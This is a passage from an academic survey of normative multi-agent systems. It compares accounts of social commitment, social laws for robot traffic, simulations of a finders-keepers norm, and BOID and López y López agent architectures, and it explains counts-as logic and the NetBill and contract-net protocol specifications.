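A drawback of this approach is that members no longer have an automatic duty to keep each other informed. In the theory of Levesque and colleagues, B's duty to signal follows from the definition, but in a team built from commitments somebody has to add it. Jennings (1993), in *Commitments and Conventions*, had already distinguished commitments, which he treated as pledges to follow a course of action, from conventions, which he treated as the means of monitoring those pledges when circumstances change.

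### Castelfranchi's social commitment

Singh says that researchers in artificial intelligence resisted the idea of social commitments, and that he was grateful for the support of Cristiano Castelfranchi, who brought ideas from social psychology to the field. In his own 1995 account, Castelfranchi defined a social commitment as the commitment of one agent to another, and insisted that it differs from an individual commitment that several agents share. It relates a debtor, a creditor, an action the debtor is to perform, and a witness before whom the debtor takes it on. In E's debt to M, the action is paying $1,200, and G's operator can serve as the witness because it records the order.

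Castelfranchi required more than a debtor's declaration:

- The creditor has the promised action or result as a goal, as M wants to be paid.
- The debtor and creditor mutually know that this is the creditor's goal.
- The creditor commits to accepting the commitment.
- The debtor commits to not opposing the creditor's complaints if it goes back on its word.

On this view, the same act that places an obligation on the debtor also gives the creditor new entitlements. M may check whether E is arranging the payment, demand the money, and complain if it does not come. Before the click, it would have been absurd for M to ask whether E had sent $1,200. If E had only told M that it planned to buy some laptops next year, M would know E's intention but could demand nothing.

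In Hohfeld's terms, M has a liberty to complain, and the rule about complaints adds a claim that E not oppose the complaint.

Castelfranchi wanted social commitment to fill the gap between the individual and the group. He argued that one agent's commitment to another must be defined before group commitment can be. He then proposed a notion of organisational commitment to account for the structure of stable organisations. Roles matter to this structure because they carry duties and entitlements. When E's purchasing clerk leaves, for example, E can demand the same work from whoever takes over.

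His reasons for including the parties' goals are clearest in *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* (Castelfranchi 1997). He treats goal delegation and goal adoption as the basic ingredients of social commitment. In delegation, one agent relies on another for something it wants, and in adoption the other agent takes on that goal. If the creditor wanted nothing, the debtor would have no goal to adopt. Castelfranchi also argues that the social goals in members' minds hold joint activity together. He rejects the idea of a group as one "shared mind", because collective action depends on what individuals want from and for each other.

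He did not think that minds explain everything. Agents can depend on each other in ways that none of them planned or noticed, and he wanted models to include these dependencies too. *Social and individual commitment*, a paper from the same period, formalised parts of his account in the belief-desire-intention model of agents.

### Does a mailed offer bind?

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, agreed with Castelfranchi that social commitments are irreducible to mental states in general and that roles are normative. But he thought that Castelfranchi's extra conditions hold only in particular cases. For example, he says that if he offers a student a research assistantship by letter, he is committed as soon as he mails it. The student may decline the offer or claim it within the permitted time. If the letter gets lost, he escapes the commitment only because nobody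 else knows of it, and anyone who produced the letter could prove that the commitment had existed.

Singh treats the creditor's wishes as part of the pragmatics of commitments (how agents use them), not their semantics (what they are). Creditors usually want what debtors promise them, and a creditor who does not can release the debtor. Singh compares the stronger definition to a rule that a proposition can be true only if somebody believes it to be false. This rule is silly as a condition on truth but reasonable as a guide to which truths are worth mentioning.

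Singh says much the same about complaints. Some groups expect a defaulting debtor to accept them meekly and others do not, so each group can set its own policy. He also sees a potential infinite regress in accepting commitments, because if accepting a commitment is itself a commitment, it seems to need acceptance in turn.

Mutual knowledge is the least suitable of Castelfranchi's conditions for software agents, because they cannot create it by sending messages over an unreliable network. He kept this condition even though he had rejected the idea of a shared mind. A marketplace could accept a delivery receipt instead, but a receipt shows only that the message arrived.

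Castelfranchi also allowed commitments to arise from silence. An agent that does not deny what another expects of it becomes committed, unless something defeats the commitment. Suppose M writes to E that it is counting on the usual January order, and E does not reply. On this view, E may owe M an order. Singh finds the notion useful but would make it a matter of group policy, so that E's silence commits E only if the group G has such a rule.

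### An unread offer and an unwanted promise

Suppose M sends P an offer of its last laptop for $1,200, open until Friday. P's mail server is down until Thursday. On Wednesday M sells the laptop to somebody else for $1,300. P reads the offer on Thursday and pays at once.

On Singh's account, sending the offer gave M a conditional commitment to deliver if E paid. P's payment meets the condition, so M owes E a laptop and violates its commitment if it cannot supply one. On Castelfranchi's account, M had no commitment on Wednesday and was free to sell, because E had neither seen nor accepted the offer.

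Singh's verdict suits a marketplace better. Buyers can rely on an offer without writing back to confirm it, and G's operator can settle the dispute from its records. But the operator must know the conventions of the trade. Singh notes that a price quoted to a business may stand for 30 days and an airline fare for a minute, while a stock quote may be only a report of the last known price, not an offer.

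He also argues that Castelfranchi's account leaves the period between offer and acceptance undefined, although the debtor is already "on the line" if the creditor accepts. This is slightly unfair, because Hohfeld would describe E as having a power to bind M by accepting. But that power alone gives M no reason to keep the laptop until Friday, whereas M's conditional commitment does.

Suppose that M promises to send a salesman to E's office every Monday, and E wants no visits. For Singh, M is committed and violates its commitment if the salesman stays at home, even though E is pleased. For Castelfranchi, there is no commitment to violate, because E does not have the visits as a goal and has not accepted the promise. Castelfranchi's answer is closer to the ordinary idea of a promise.

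Whether the creditor must accept a commitment matters more when the promised act is harmful. Castelfranchi worried that, without acceptance, an agent could use a commitment to make a threat. If M commits to E to post false reviews of E, Singh's definition makes E the creditor, which seems to entitle E to demand the reviews that would harm it. Singh replied that a malicious agent can do harm whether or not its victim accepts the commitment. The victim can resist, ignore the commitment, or treat it as a misunderstanding and release the debtor.

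Singh adds that creditors sometimes have to live with unwelcome commitments. In his example, an organisation's president commits to all its members to punish the treasurer in the event of embezzlement, and one member, Bob, later becomes treasurer. Bob is now the creditor of a commitment to punish him if he embezzles. This shows that a commitment can continue after the creditor's wishes change, but not that it can begin without the creditor's acceptance, since Bob may have accepted it at a meeting.

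Singh's definition is therefore better for an operator who must decide, from messages alone, what strangers' agents owe each other. Castelfranchi's is better for explaining cooperation among people, or for designing an agent that works closely with them, since such an agent should notice whether anyone wants its help.

Singh can add acceptance where a case calls for it. For example, M can commit to shipping the laptop if E commits to paying on receipt, so that M owes nothing until E agrees. Castelfranchi's definition, as Singh points out, cannot express the one-sided offer. But the nested version makes E's agreement a condition only for shipping, not for M's having a commitment, so the unwanted Monday visits still count as a commitment.

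### What remained in dispute

Singh's retrospective lists cancellation and the role of the mind as continuing disagreements. Castelfranchi's side appears there only in Singh's words.

Singh holds that a debtor can cancel a commitment at will and that the context, such as a marketplace, should decide the consequences. The marketplace may impose no penalty if a tsunami destroys the factory and the merchant refunds the customer, but it may expel the merchant or pursue it for fraud if it cancels because it can now get a higher price. Singh argues that requiring the creditor's consent to cancel would be regimentation and so violate the debtor's autonomy.

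That argument confuses power with ability. If M needs E's consent to cancel, M lacks the power to end its commitment alone, but it is still able to keep the laptop, which would break the commitment rather than cancel it. A marketplace of autonomous agents could therefore use either consent rules or penalties.

The disagreement over whether to define commitments by mental states is harder to resolve. Singh imagines that a trustworthy friend promises him a ride to the airport but does not appear, because he forgot or had an emergency. The friend has violated his commitment, and anyone can see this without knowing what he believed or intended. Singh fears that a definition based on beliefs and goals would prevent even such simple judgements.

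Castelfranchi's conditions, though, mainly concern whether a commitment existed. If the friend promised and Singh wanted the ride and accepted it, the friend's failure to appear is a violation on both accounts. The conditions are harder to apply between software agents that belong to strangers, where an observer cannot check what the creditor wanted or what the parties mutually knew. Singh avoids that problem by treating a commitment as a public fact. Castelfranchi went on to ask what must happen in an agent's mind before it accepts a norm.

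## Social laws and agents that weigh norms, 1992 to 2005

An agent does not need to reason about norms if its programmer ensures in advance that it obeys them. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, developed this idea with a Stanford project in mind. The project was to fill a planned building with about 100 mobile robots, with members of the department each programming their own. No single programmer could anticipate every encounter between the robots, and robots that had to settle each encounter as it arose might have to negotiate at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a middle course, in which designers fix a few restrictions beforehand, such as keeping to the right of a path, and programmers plan freely within them. They called these restrictions social laws.

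### Traffic laws on a grid

They worked out the idea on an n-by-n grid. Robots move one cell at a time towards target cells that they receive at random times, and two robots collide if they are in the same cell. A move takes one unit of time and one of energy, but the first move after a stop takes c units of each, where c is greater than 1.

A law can keep robots apart even if they cannot sense each other, by sending them all round the same circuit. They move left along even rows and right along odd rows, step down at the end of each row, and return to the top along the rightmost column. Since they all keep moving at the same speed, no robot catches up with another. The law leaves the programmers nothing to plan, and every robot eventually reaches any target, but on a 10 × 10 grid a robot needs 99 steps to return to the cell it has just left.

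A more elaborate law does better if each robot can sense others one cell away. It lays a coarse network of one-way streets over the grid, with alternate rows running right and left and alternate columns running down and up. Robots cross junctions in order of arrival and may turn only a small, fixed number of times. On entering the block that contains its target, a robot pauses for slightly more than 2n time units and then crosses the block in a fixed number of steps. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that no collisions occur. They also proved that a robot that would need t time units on an empty grid can reach its target in

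t + 2n + o(n)

time units, where o(n) is a remainder that becomes negligible beside n on large grids. A trip of n units therefore takes about three times as long as it would with no other robots. Long trips use hardly any extra energy, because a robot can switch itself off during the pause. If restarting is cheap, the designers can drop the pause, and the trip takes only about ct units. These results require a large grid with few robots, at most on the order of √n.

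### What makes a social law useful

The general theory describes an agent by its possible states and actions. A social law is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action. A constraint (a, φ) rules out action a in every state where the sentence φ is true. The designers mark some states as focal, meaning that agents may have to travel between them. A law is useful if, for any two focal states s₁ and s₂, an agent in s₁ has a legal plan that is certain to reach s₂ whatever the other agents do.

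In a corridor whose two ends are the focal states, a step forward may end in a collision if there is no law, so no plan is certain to work. A law against walking on the left is useful because it makes every step on the right safe. A law against walking altogether also prevents collisions, but nobody can reach the other end. Each restriction makes the remaining actions more predictable but leaves agents fewer actions to choose from.

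Finding a useful law is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed law fairly quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a search for a law. In the puzzle, the solver has to choose values that make every clause true, where a typical clause is "x or y or not-z". Each clause becomes a step that the agent must take, using an action named after one of the clause's parts. The action "x" works only if the law forbids the action "not-x", and vice versa, so the two can never both work. If a law lets the agent complete every step, the actions that work therefore give values that solve the puzzle.

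Shoham and Tennenholtz did not think this ruled out automatic design, because designers need to find a law only once, before the system runs. They also identified easier cases, such as agents made up of a few components that each depend on only a few laws. Galimullin and Kuijer (2024) showed in *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* that finding a law is still NP-complete when the conditions can refer to what groups of agents can bring about. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, used minimality and simplicity to choose between useful laws.

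All of these guarantees depend on every agent obeying the law. In the formal model, an action that the law rules out leads to no state, so the model cannot describe what happens after a violation. Meyer and Wieringa had found the same fault in specifications of computer systems. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledged that they assumed obedience and left open how vulnerable a society would be to rogue agents. Tennenholtz (1998) gave a partial answer with "stable" social laws, which make it irrational for an agent to deviate. But an agent with a faulty program, or with goals that the designers did not foresee, may deviate anyway.

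### From recognising a norm to acting on it

Rosaria Conte and Castelfranchi argued in the 1990s that an autonomous agent must represent a norm in its own mind to decide whether to follow it. Castelfranchi (2013) later stressed that norms give an agent goals as well as removing actions from its repertoire. For instance, a duty to pay M within seven days gives E a goal.

In their account, an agent forms a belief that a norm exists and applies to it, and this belief can produce a goal. The goal then competes with the agent's other goals and may become an intention, on which the agent acts. Suppose that P receives a message telling all buyers on G to confirm deliveries within two days. Compliance can fail at any stage:

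1. **Recognition.** P may take the message for a request, or for a forgery, and form no belief that there is a norm.
2. **Adoption.** P may believe that G has the norm but not take confirming deliveries as a goal.
3. **Intention.** P may have the goal but give priority to another, such as placing an urgent order.
4. **Action.** P may intend to confirm the delivery but find that the website is down.

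All four cases look the same from outside because no confirmation arrives, but their remedies differ. A clearer message would help in the first case but not in the third.

*Simulating Norms, Social Inequality, and Functional Change in Artificial Societies* (Saam and Harrer, 1999) summarises Conte and Castelfranchi's comparison of three ways to build a norm into an agent. A built-in constraint is the most reliable, but it can express only prohibitions, and the agent cannot change it while running. An ordinary goal can express a positive duty, but the agent will drop it when something more urgent comes up. An obligation is a distinct mental object that falls between the two. The agent can acquire one while running and can decide to violate it, but it is harder to give up than an ordinary goal.

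Conte and Castelfranchi distinguished "norm-abiding" behaviour, which merely matches a norm, from "norm-governed" behaviour, which results from reasoning about one. They expected norm-governed agents to do better because they could avoid following a rule where it was pointless or self-destructive, but conceded that they were far from being able to test this. Their simulation, published in 1995, used the simpler norm-abiding agents.

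### Finders keepers

The simulation tested a norm that food belongs to whoever finds it. The world was a 10 × 10 grid whose opposite edges joined, with 50 agents and 25 items of food. Each agent started with a strength of 40, gained 20 when it ate an item, and lost 1 when it moved and 4 when it attacked another agent. After an agent ate an item, a new one appeared in a random cell.

Eating took time, and meanwhile another agent could attack the eater for its food. Food that appeared in an agent's own cell or one of the four cells beside it belonged to that agent. If no free food was available at a lower cost, an agent followed one of three rules:

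- **Blind:** attack any agent that is eating.
- **Strategic:** attack an eater that is no stronger than you.
- **Normative:** attack an eater unless the food belongs to it.

In the first experiments, all 50 agents followed the same rule. *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance* (Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci, 1998) reprints the results, which are averages over 100 runs of 2,000 rounds each. Inequality is the standard deviation of the agents' strengths at the end of a run.

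| Rule | Average strength | Inequality | Attacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 4,287 | 1,443 | 9,235 |
| Strategic | 4,727 | 1,775 | 4,634 |
| Normative | 5,585 | 604 | 3,018 |

Agents following the norm made about a third as many attacks as agents following the blind rule, and their average strength was 30% higher. Some attacks remained because an agent could be eating food that did not belong to it. The strategic rule halved attacks but produced the most inequality, since strong agents robbed weak ones and were rarely robbed in return.

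(A replication, Hales (2002), in *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms*, describes the strength figures as totals for the whole population. They must be averages, as Saam and Harrer label them. If 50 agents shared a total strength of 4,287, the standard deviation could not exceed about 600, even if one agent had all of it.)

When only half the population followed the norm, the agents that followed it did worse than the others. Normative agents mixed with blind agents ended with an average strength of 4,124, compared with 5,221 for the blind agents. The gap was wider when they were mixed with strategic agents, with 2,634 for the normative agents and 5,897 for the strategic ones. The normative agents left other agents' property alone, while the others kept taking theirs.

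### Cheaters and reputations

Castelfranchi and colleagues then gave the norm followers a memory. If an agent attacked a norm follower that was eating its own food, the victim marked the attacker as a cheater and applied the strategic rule to it from then on. In a further version, norm followers also exchanged lists of cheaters with neighbours they had not marked. Marks were permanent, and in every case half the agents were cheaters who followed the strategic rule.

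| How norm followers learn who cheats | Their strength | Cheaters' strength | Their attacks | Cheaters' attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They do not (1995 experiment) | 2,634 | 5,897 | 2,034 | 3,168 |
| From their own experience | 3,764 | 5,973 | 1,284 | 3,142 |
| From experience and neighbours | 4,734 | 4,968 | 2,031 | 2,417 |

Exchanging reputations nearly closed the gap, although the cheaters still finished about 5% stronger than the norm followers. Compared with learning from experience alone, the norm followers gained about as much strength as the cheaters lost, and the total number of attacks hardly changed. Castelfranchi and colleagues therefore describe the effect as redistributing the burden of following the norm.

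Norm followers still could not warn each other about a cheater until it had robbed at least one of them. Hales prevented most of these first thefts by attaching reputations to whole groups, so that a single theft gave every member of the thief's group a bad reputation. With the population split into a group of cheaters and a group of norm followers who exchanged reputations, the norm followers finished ahead, by 4,559 to 3,730. Hales then had one cheater and one norm follower switch groups. Both groups soon had a bad reputation, agents treated nearly all others as cheaters, and the cheaters were ahead again, by 4,146 to 3,993. The method therefore works only when group membership predicts conduct almost perfectly.

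### What built-in strategies leave out

None of the agents in these simulations decides whether to follow the norm. Saam and Harrer observe that the norm is a built-in constraint under Conte and Castelfranchi's own classification, and argue that the cheaters cannot violate it because it is not imposed on them. Only the norm followers could be said to break the norm, when they take a known cheater's own food.

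Simulations with fixed strategies can still show how a given mix of behaviour affects a group and which members it harms. In this one, unconditional compliance benefits everyone when all agents comply, but badly harms the compliers when some do not. The simulation cannot show that agents would adopt the norm or keep to it. A norm follower that ends up with less than half the strength of its neighbours has a strong reason to start cheating, but the program does not allow it to switch.

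The size of the effects also depends on details of the program. The original agents acted simultaneously, while Hales picked one agent at a time at random. This change raised attacks in the all-blind population from 9,235 to 15,943 and lowered them in the all-normative population from 3,018 to 940. The three rules still ranked the same on strength, inequality and attacks, which is better evidence for the general result than any single figure. Hales also warns against applying the result to human societies, because nobody had checked the model's assumptions against a real society.

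Saam and Harrer changed the economy. In their version, agents occasionally paired up, died, and left their combined strength to two children. When the children inherited equally, the norm still produced the least inequality. When one child inherited 90%, it seemed to produce the most:

| Rule | Average strength | Inequality | Inequality ÷ average strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 4,852 | 7,662 | 1.58 |
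| Strategic | 5,958 | 9,304 | 1.56 |
| Normative | 7,404 | 11,392 | 1.54 |

Saam and Harrer conclude that the norm reduces inequality only in fairly egalitarian societies and increases it in most others. They trace the argument to Marx, who held that norms serve the ruling class. The last column, which they do not report, weakens this conclusion. Absolute differences between agents were larger under the norm because the agents were richer, but the ratio of inequality to average strength was practically the same under all three rules. In the original simulation, the norm had cut this ratio from 0.34 under the blind rule to 0.11, so unequal inheritance seems to have cancelled the norm's equalising effect, not reversed it.

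### Ranking beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires

In 2001, Jan Broersen, Leendert van der Torre and colleagues introduced an architecture in which the agent itself settles conflicts between norms and its other attitudes. They called it BOID, after its four components: beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each component contains if-then rules. The agent starts with what it observes and repeatedly applies the highest-ranking rule that adds something new without contradicting what it already has. When no such rule is left, the agent chooses its goals from the resulting consistent set of conclusions.

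The ranking of the components defines the type of agent. A realistic agent ranks beliefs first, which rules out wishful thinking. A social agent ranks obligations above desires, and a selfish agent does the opposite. Six of the 24 possible rankings of the four components put beliefs first.

Suppose that E now tells P to spend at most $1,250 on M's $1,200 laptop, including delivery. P's developer has given it a desire for next-day delivery, for which M charges $100. P has four rules:

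- **Belief 1:** if delivery is next-day, the cost is over the limit.
- **Belief 2:** if the cost is within the limit, delivery is not next-day.
- **Obligation:** the cost is within the limit.
- **Desire:** delivery is next-day.

At first neither belief applies, because P has concluded nothing about the cost or the delivery. What happens next depends on the ranking:

| Step | Social P: obligation before desire | Selfish P: desire before obligation |
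|---|---|---|
| 1 | The obligation adds "within the limit". | The desire adds "next-day delivery". |
| 2 | Belief 2 adds "not next-day". | Belief 1 adds "over the limit". |
| 3 | The desire would contradict step 2, so P drops it. | The obligation would contradict step 2, so P drops it. |
| Outcome | P chooses standard delivery for at most $50. | P pays $1,300 and violates E's limit. |

Intentions can change the outcome. If P had already settled on next-day delivery before E set the limit, the delivery rule would be an intention. A social agent that ranks intentions above obligations would then keep to its plan and overspend.

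Unlike the cheaters in the food simulation, the selfish P has the norm among its rules and violates it. Ranking whole components is crude, because a social agent would give up even its most important desire for the most trivial obligation. BOID also lets designers rank individual rules, but they must then decide in advance how important each rule is.

### Norms with addressees, rewards and punishments

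To weigh a norm against its own goals, an agent needs to know more than what the norm requires. In *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems* (2005), López y López, Luck and d'Inverno proposed a single structure for all norms and wrote it in Z, a specification language based on set theory. The right-hand column applies this structure to E's debt, with some invented details.

| Component | E's debt to M |
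|---|---|
| Normative goals: what the norm requires | M receives $1,200 within seven days. |
| Addressees: who must achieve it | E |
| Beneficiaries: who gains from it | M |
| Context: when the norm applies | P has confirmed the order. |
| Exceptions: when failure is excusable | M already owes E the same amount. |
| Rewards | E gets a better buyer rating. |
| Punishments | G suspends E's account. |

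Every norm must have normative goals, addressees and a context, but beneficiaries, rewards and punishments are optional. Making beneficiaries optional is consistent with Singh's point that the creditor of a commitment need not benefit from it.

A normative agent in this framework has adopted a set of norms, some of which it intends to comply with and others it has rejected. An agent can thus join a society, accept its norms as applying to it, and still decide to violate one. López y López and colleagues wanted this decision to depend on the agent's goals and on its motivations, which determine how important each goal is. Earlier models had agents calculate what they would gain by complying, or their chance of being caught. The three researchers considered such calculations too specific to cover all the ways an autonomous agent might respond to a norm.

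Lopez y Lopez (2003), in *Social Power and Norms*, had already defined several strategies for deciding whether to comply with a norm, and simulated societies that combined them. Among the simplest, a social agent complies with every norm and a rebellious agent with none, while a fearful agent complies if there is a punishment and a greedy agent if there is a reward. The strategies are still fixed, but the last two depend on the content of the norm. If G stopped suspending accounts, a fearful buyer would stop paying, while a greedy buyer would go on paying for the sake of its rating. The norm in the food simulation carried no reward or punishment, so the normative agents there had nothing comparable to respond to.

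Punishments also need somebody to carry them out. López y López and colleagues therefore link norms so that complying with or violating one norm can activate another. If a student does not pay for a room in a university hall, for example, a second norm states what the hall's managers must do. They call the second norm an enforcement norm if its normative goals include every punishment that the first one lists. Offenders then know what punishment to expect, and enforcers know the limits on what they may impose. But enforcers are autonomous agents too, and may reject the enforcement norm unless a further norm gives them a reason to comply.

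When E fails to pay, an enforcement norm of this kind gives G's operator a duty to suspend E's account, but the suspension takes effect only if G's rules also give the operator the power to suspend.

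## Institutional power and acts that count, from 1996

If G's operator announces a suspension that G's rules give it no power to impose, E's account stays open. Auctions work the same way. When a registered bidder raises her hand at $500, the price goes up, but it doesn't change when an unregistered visitor makes the same movement. Anyone automating the auction has to specify this difference, and a list of what people may do does not include it. If the house forbade unregistered visitors to raise their hands, the visitor's gesture would be a violation, but the ban would not settle whether he had made a bid.

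### Regulative and constitutive rules

In *Speech Acts* (1969), the philosopher John Searle distinguished regulative rules from constitutive rules. Regulative rules, such as table manners, govern conduct that could exist without them, such as eating. Constitutive rules make a kind of conduct possible, as the rules of chess do for checkmate. Searle gave constitutive rules the form "X counts as Y in context C". At the auction, X is raising a hand, Y is making a bid, and C includes the requirement that the person has registered. Searle called the results, such as the fact that the bidding stands at $500, institutional facts.

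A constitutive rule connects two different acts. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, give the example of a chairperson who closes a meeting by banging the table with a mallet. If anyone else banged the table with it, the meeting would continue. They call an act "valid" if the agent had the power to perform it at that moment. An invalid bid, for example, signals that somebody meant to bid but has no effect on the price.

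### Jones and Sergot's conditional

Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot turned Searle's form into a logic in 1996. They wrote A ⇒ₛ B for "A counts as B in institution s". Logically equivalent sentences can replace each other on either side of the arrow, and three further principles govern it:

- **Joining results.** If A ⇒ₛ B and A ⇒ₛ C, then A ⇒ₛ (B ∧ C). If a raised hand counts as a bid and also as acceptance of the house's terms, it counts as both together.
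- **Joining means.** If A ⇒ₛ C and B ⇒ₛ C, then (A ∨ B) ⇒ₛ C. If a raised hand counts as a bid and so does a nod, then "a hand or a nod" counts as a bid.
- **Chaining.** If A ⇒ₛ B and B ⇒ₛ C, then A ⇒ₛ C. If a raised hand counts as a bid, and a bid counts as an offer to buy, then a raised hand counts as an offer to buy.

The "counts as" conditional lacks two familiar rules about "if". The first would allow extra conditions on the left of the arrow, but a raised hand may count as a bid when a raised hand together with a shout of "I'm only waving" need not. The second would allow a weaker statement on the right, so that a raised hand would count as "a bid or a marriage". This is the same absurd step that turned a permission to buy a laptop into a permission to buy a laptop or a yacht.

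A second operator, Dₛ, covers whatever holds as far as the institution is concerned, including its general constraints. It is linked to the arrow by the principle

(A ⇒ₛ B) → Dₛ(A → B)

So if the auction house recognises that the hand went up, it must also recognise the bid. But one fact can imply another for the house without counting as it. If the house takes no bids without a deposit, then as far as the house is concerned, anyone who has bid has paid a deposit, even though making a bid does not count as paying one.

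Power can now be defined with the action operator from Kanger's logic, in which Eₓ A means that x brings it about that A. Agent x has the power to bring about B in institution s, by means of A, if

Eₓ A ⇒ₛ Eₓ B

Let A be "x's hand is up" and B be "the price is $500". The formula is true of the registered bidder and false of the man from the rain, although Eₓ A is true of both. The two subscripts can differ, so the formula can also describe one party acting for another. P's clicking "confirm" counts on G as E's placing an order, written Eₚ A ⇒ₛ Eₑ B, where s is G, A is now "the button has been clicked" and B is "the order exists".

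The definition contains neither O nor Perm, so the house can register one of its own employees as a bidder and forbid her to bid, and the same logic can contain both statements without contradiction. The definition does not mention intention either, so unlike Lindahl and Reidhav's, it applies to P's click regardless of what P intended. Because it is so general, the formula does not explain why some acts have the effects they do, and whoever writes the rules of s has to decide that.

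### Classification or constitution

"Counts as" also appears in rules that do not seem to create anything. For example, the rules of a park that bans vehicles may include one under which bicycles count as vehicles. Davide Grossi, John-Jules Meyer and Frank Dignum asked in 2006 whether counting-as is classification or constitution, and used modal logic to separate the two readings.

*Revisiting Constitutive Rules* compares the same two examples. The bicycle rule looks like a definition, since no new fact arises when a bicycle reaches the park gate, so the natural formal tool is subsumption, which places one category inside another. The raised hand seems to create a bid that did not exist before, so an account of it has to include change over time.

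The two readings need different logics. If every bicycle is a vehicle, then every red bicycle is a vehicle. Classification therefore allows extra conditions on the left, which Jones and Sergot's arrow does not. A single marketplace needs both readings. Under G's rules, a tablet with a keyboard might count as a laptop, which is classification, and a click might count as an order, which creates a debt. A program that treated the second rule like the first could not represent when the debt begins.

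Creating an institutional fact also differs from causing a physical one. In *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, Herzig, Lorini and Troquard distinguish the two and make the agent's role part of the counts-as rule. If the man from the rain knocks off his neighbour's hat as he raises his arm, the hat falls whether or not he has registered, but raising his arm counts as a bid only if he has the role of registered bidder.

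### A forbidden sale that still binds

The priest who marries a couple against his church's orders uses a power he has no permission to use. Artikis and Sergot, in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, programmed several commercial counterparts. They used a variant of NetBill, a protocol for selling digital goods. A merchant quotes a price, a consumer accepts it, and a trusted server exchanges the payment for the goods. Among the example rules for consumers are these:

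- **Power:** a consumer can make a contract by accepting a quote if a merchant validly issued it and it has not expired.
- **Permission:** a consumer may accept if it has this power and its available balance, including any overdraft, covers the price.
- **Obligation:** a consumer that has validly accepted must send payment by a deadline.
- **Ability:** a consumer can send a payment order only if its available balance covers the amount.

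Suppose the price is €40 and the consumer has €30 available. The quote is still open, so the consumer has the power to accept it, but it doesn't have permission because it can't afford the goods. If it accepts anyway, a contract exists and the consumer owes €40, which it can't pay unless more money arrives before the deadline. If none arrives, the consumer faces one sanction for accepting without permission and another for not paying.

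Artikis and Sergot suggest the ban as a way to deter consumers from contracts they will probably break. The rules leave such acceptances valid because the merchant may not have access to the consumer's bank balance. If acceptances were void whenever the balance was too low, the merchant could not tell from an acceptance whether it had made a sale.

Permission without power is less common, but it also occurs in NetBill. A merchant may send a quote if the consumer asked for one, or if it has sent that consumer fewer than ten unsolicited quotes. Artikis and Sergot offer a broad rule, which gives a merchant the power to quote to any consumer, and a strict alternative, which gives it that power only if the consumer asked.

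| The merchant's quote | Permission | Power, broad rule | Power, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The consumer asked for it | yes | yes | yes |
| Unsolicited, after five others | yes | yes | no |
| Unsolicited, after ten others | no | yes | no |

In the middle row, under the strict rule, the quote counts as an advertisement. The merchant breaks no rule by sending it, but the consumer cannot make a contract by accepting it. In the last row, under the broad rule, the consumer can accept the quote and hold the merchant to it, and the merchant pays a fine for having sent it.

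An agent's ability to act varies separately from its power and permission. A consumer with an open quote and plenty of money keeps both even if it can't act because it has crashed or its connection is down.

A merchant with an empty account cannot pay the fine, so Artikis and Sergot add that a merchant loses the power to quote once it has sent one consumer 100 unsolicited quotes. The merchant can still send messages after that, but nobody can turn them into contracts. They admit that their rules simplify the fine by reducing the merchant's balance without anyone collecting the money. In a fuller version, the server would have the power and the duty to transfer the money.

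Under one rule, a consumer loses the power to accept an unexpired quote if the merchant gives up its role after issuing it. This looks like a mistake for a real marketplace, because a merchant that regretted a low price could avoid honouring it by giving up the role, unless the rules on leaving prevented this. On Singh's account of commitments, the merchant would still owe the goods to a consumer who met the terms of the offer.

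### Tracking powers as events occur

NetBill and the protocol that Artikis, Sergot and Pitt specified run as programs. They are written in the event calculus, a notation that Robert Kowalski and Sergot introduced in 1986. Its main rule is that a fact holds at a time if some earlier event started it and no event has ended it since. Programmers add rules about which events start and end which facts. Given the list of events so far, the program computes who has which powers, permissions and obligations, and who is under sanction.

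The three researchers' example is a version of the contract-net protocol, a standard way of allocating tasks by inviting bids. A cartographer wants maps of oil deposits and explorers offer to supply them. Every agent is able to send any message at any time. An explorer has the power to bid if:

1. the cartographer has validly called for bids from it in the current round,
2. the task it offers to do is related to the one in the call,
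3. the deadline for bids has not passed, and
4. it has not already made a valid bid in that round.

In the following run, there are three explorers and at most two rounds.

| Time | Event | Did the sender have the power? | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cartographer calls for bids | yes | All three explorers gain the power to bid |
| 2 | Explorer 2 bids | yes | Explorer 2 loses the power to bid again in this round |
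| 3 | The deadline for bids passes | | Explorers 1 and 3 lose the power to bid. The cartographer can now award the task, reject the bid or call again |
| 4 | Explorer 1 bids | no | Nothing |
| 5 | The cartographer calls again, for a different map | yes | All three explorers gain the power to bid |
| 6 | Explorer 2 bids | yes | Explorer 2 loses the power to bid again |
| 7 | The deadline for bids passes | | The cartographer can award the task or reject the bid, but can't call a third time |
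| 8 | The cartographer awards the task to Explorer 2 | yes | The cartographer has no powers left for now |
| 9 | The time for making awards runs out | | Explorer 2 gains the power and the duty to report its results |
| 10 | The deadline for reporting passes with no report | | The duty ends and a sanction begins |

The cartographer receives Explorer 1's late bid at time 4 but cannot make an award on it. The bid is also forbidden, because in this protocol agents have permission to do exactly what they have the power to do. Artikis and colleagues chose that rule for simplicity and stress that power and permission have no fixed relationship in general. Explorer 1 is not sanctioned, because the protocol sanctions only unfulfilled obligations. Explorer 2's sanction is only recorded and carries no penalty.

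The last row depends on the convention that a fact still holds at the moment an event ends it. The deadline at time 10 ends Explorer 2's duty, but the duty still holds at time 10, so a rule that sanctions anyone still under the duty when the deadline passes can apply. If duties stopped holding at the moment of the deadline, the rule would never apply to anyone.

A designer may also want to know what could happen in runs that nobody has tried. For this purpose Artikis and colleagues wrote the protocol in a second language, C+, and used a program called the Causal Calculator to search the possible courses of events. With n explorers and r rounds, a round can contain n calls, n bids and a deadline. After the final round come an award, n − 1 rejections, a report, a payment and three more deadlines. The longest run therefore has

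r(2n + 1) + n + 5

steps, which is 22 for three explorers and two rounds. They asked for a run of up to 22 steps in which an explorer has a duty to report on a task that it was never awarded, and the program found none. Since no run is longer, that settles the question for a group of this size, and a short proof from the rules covers larger groups.

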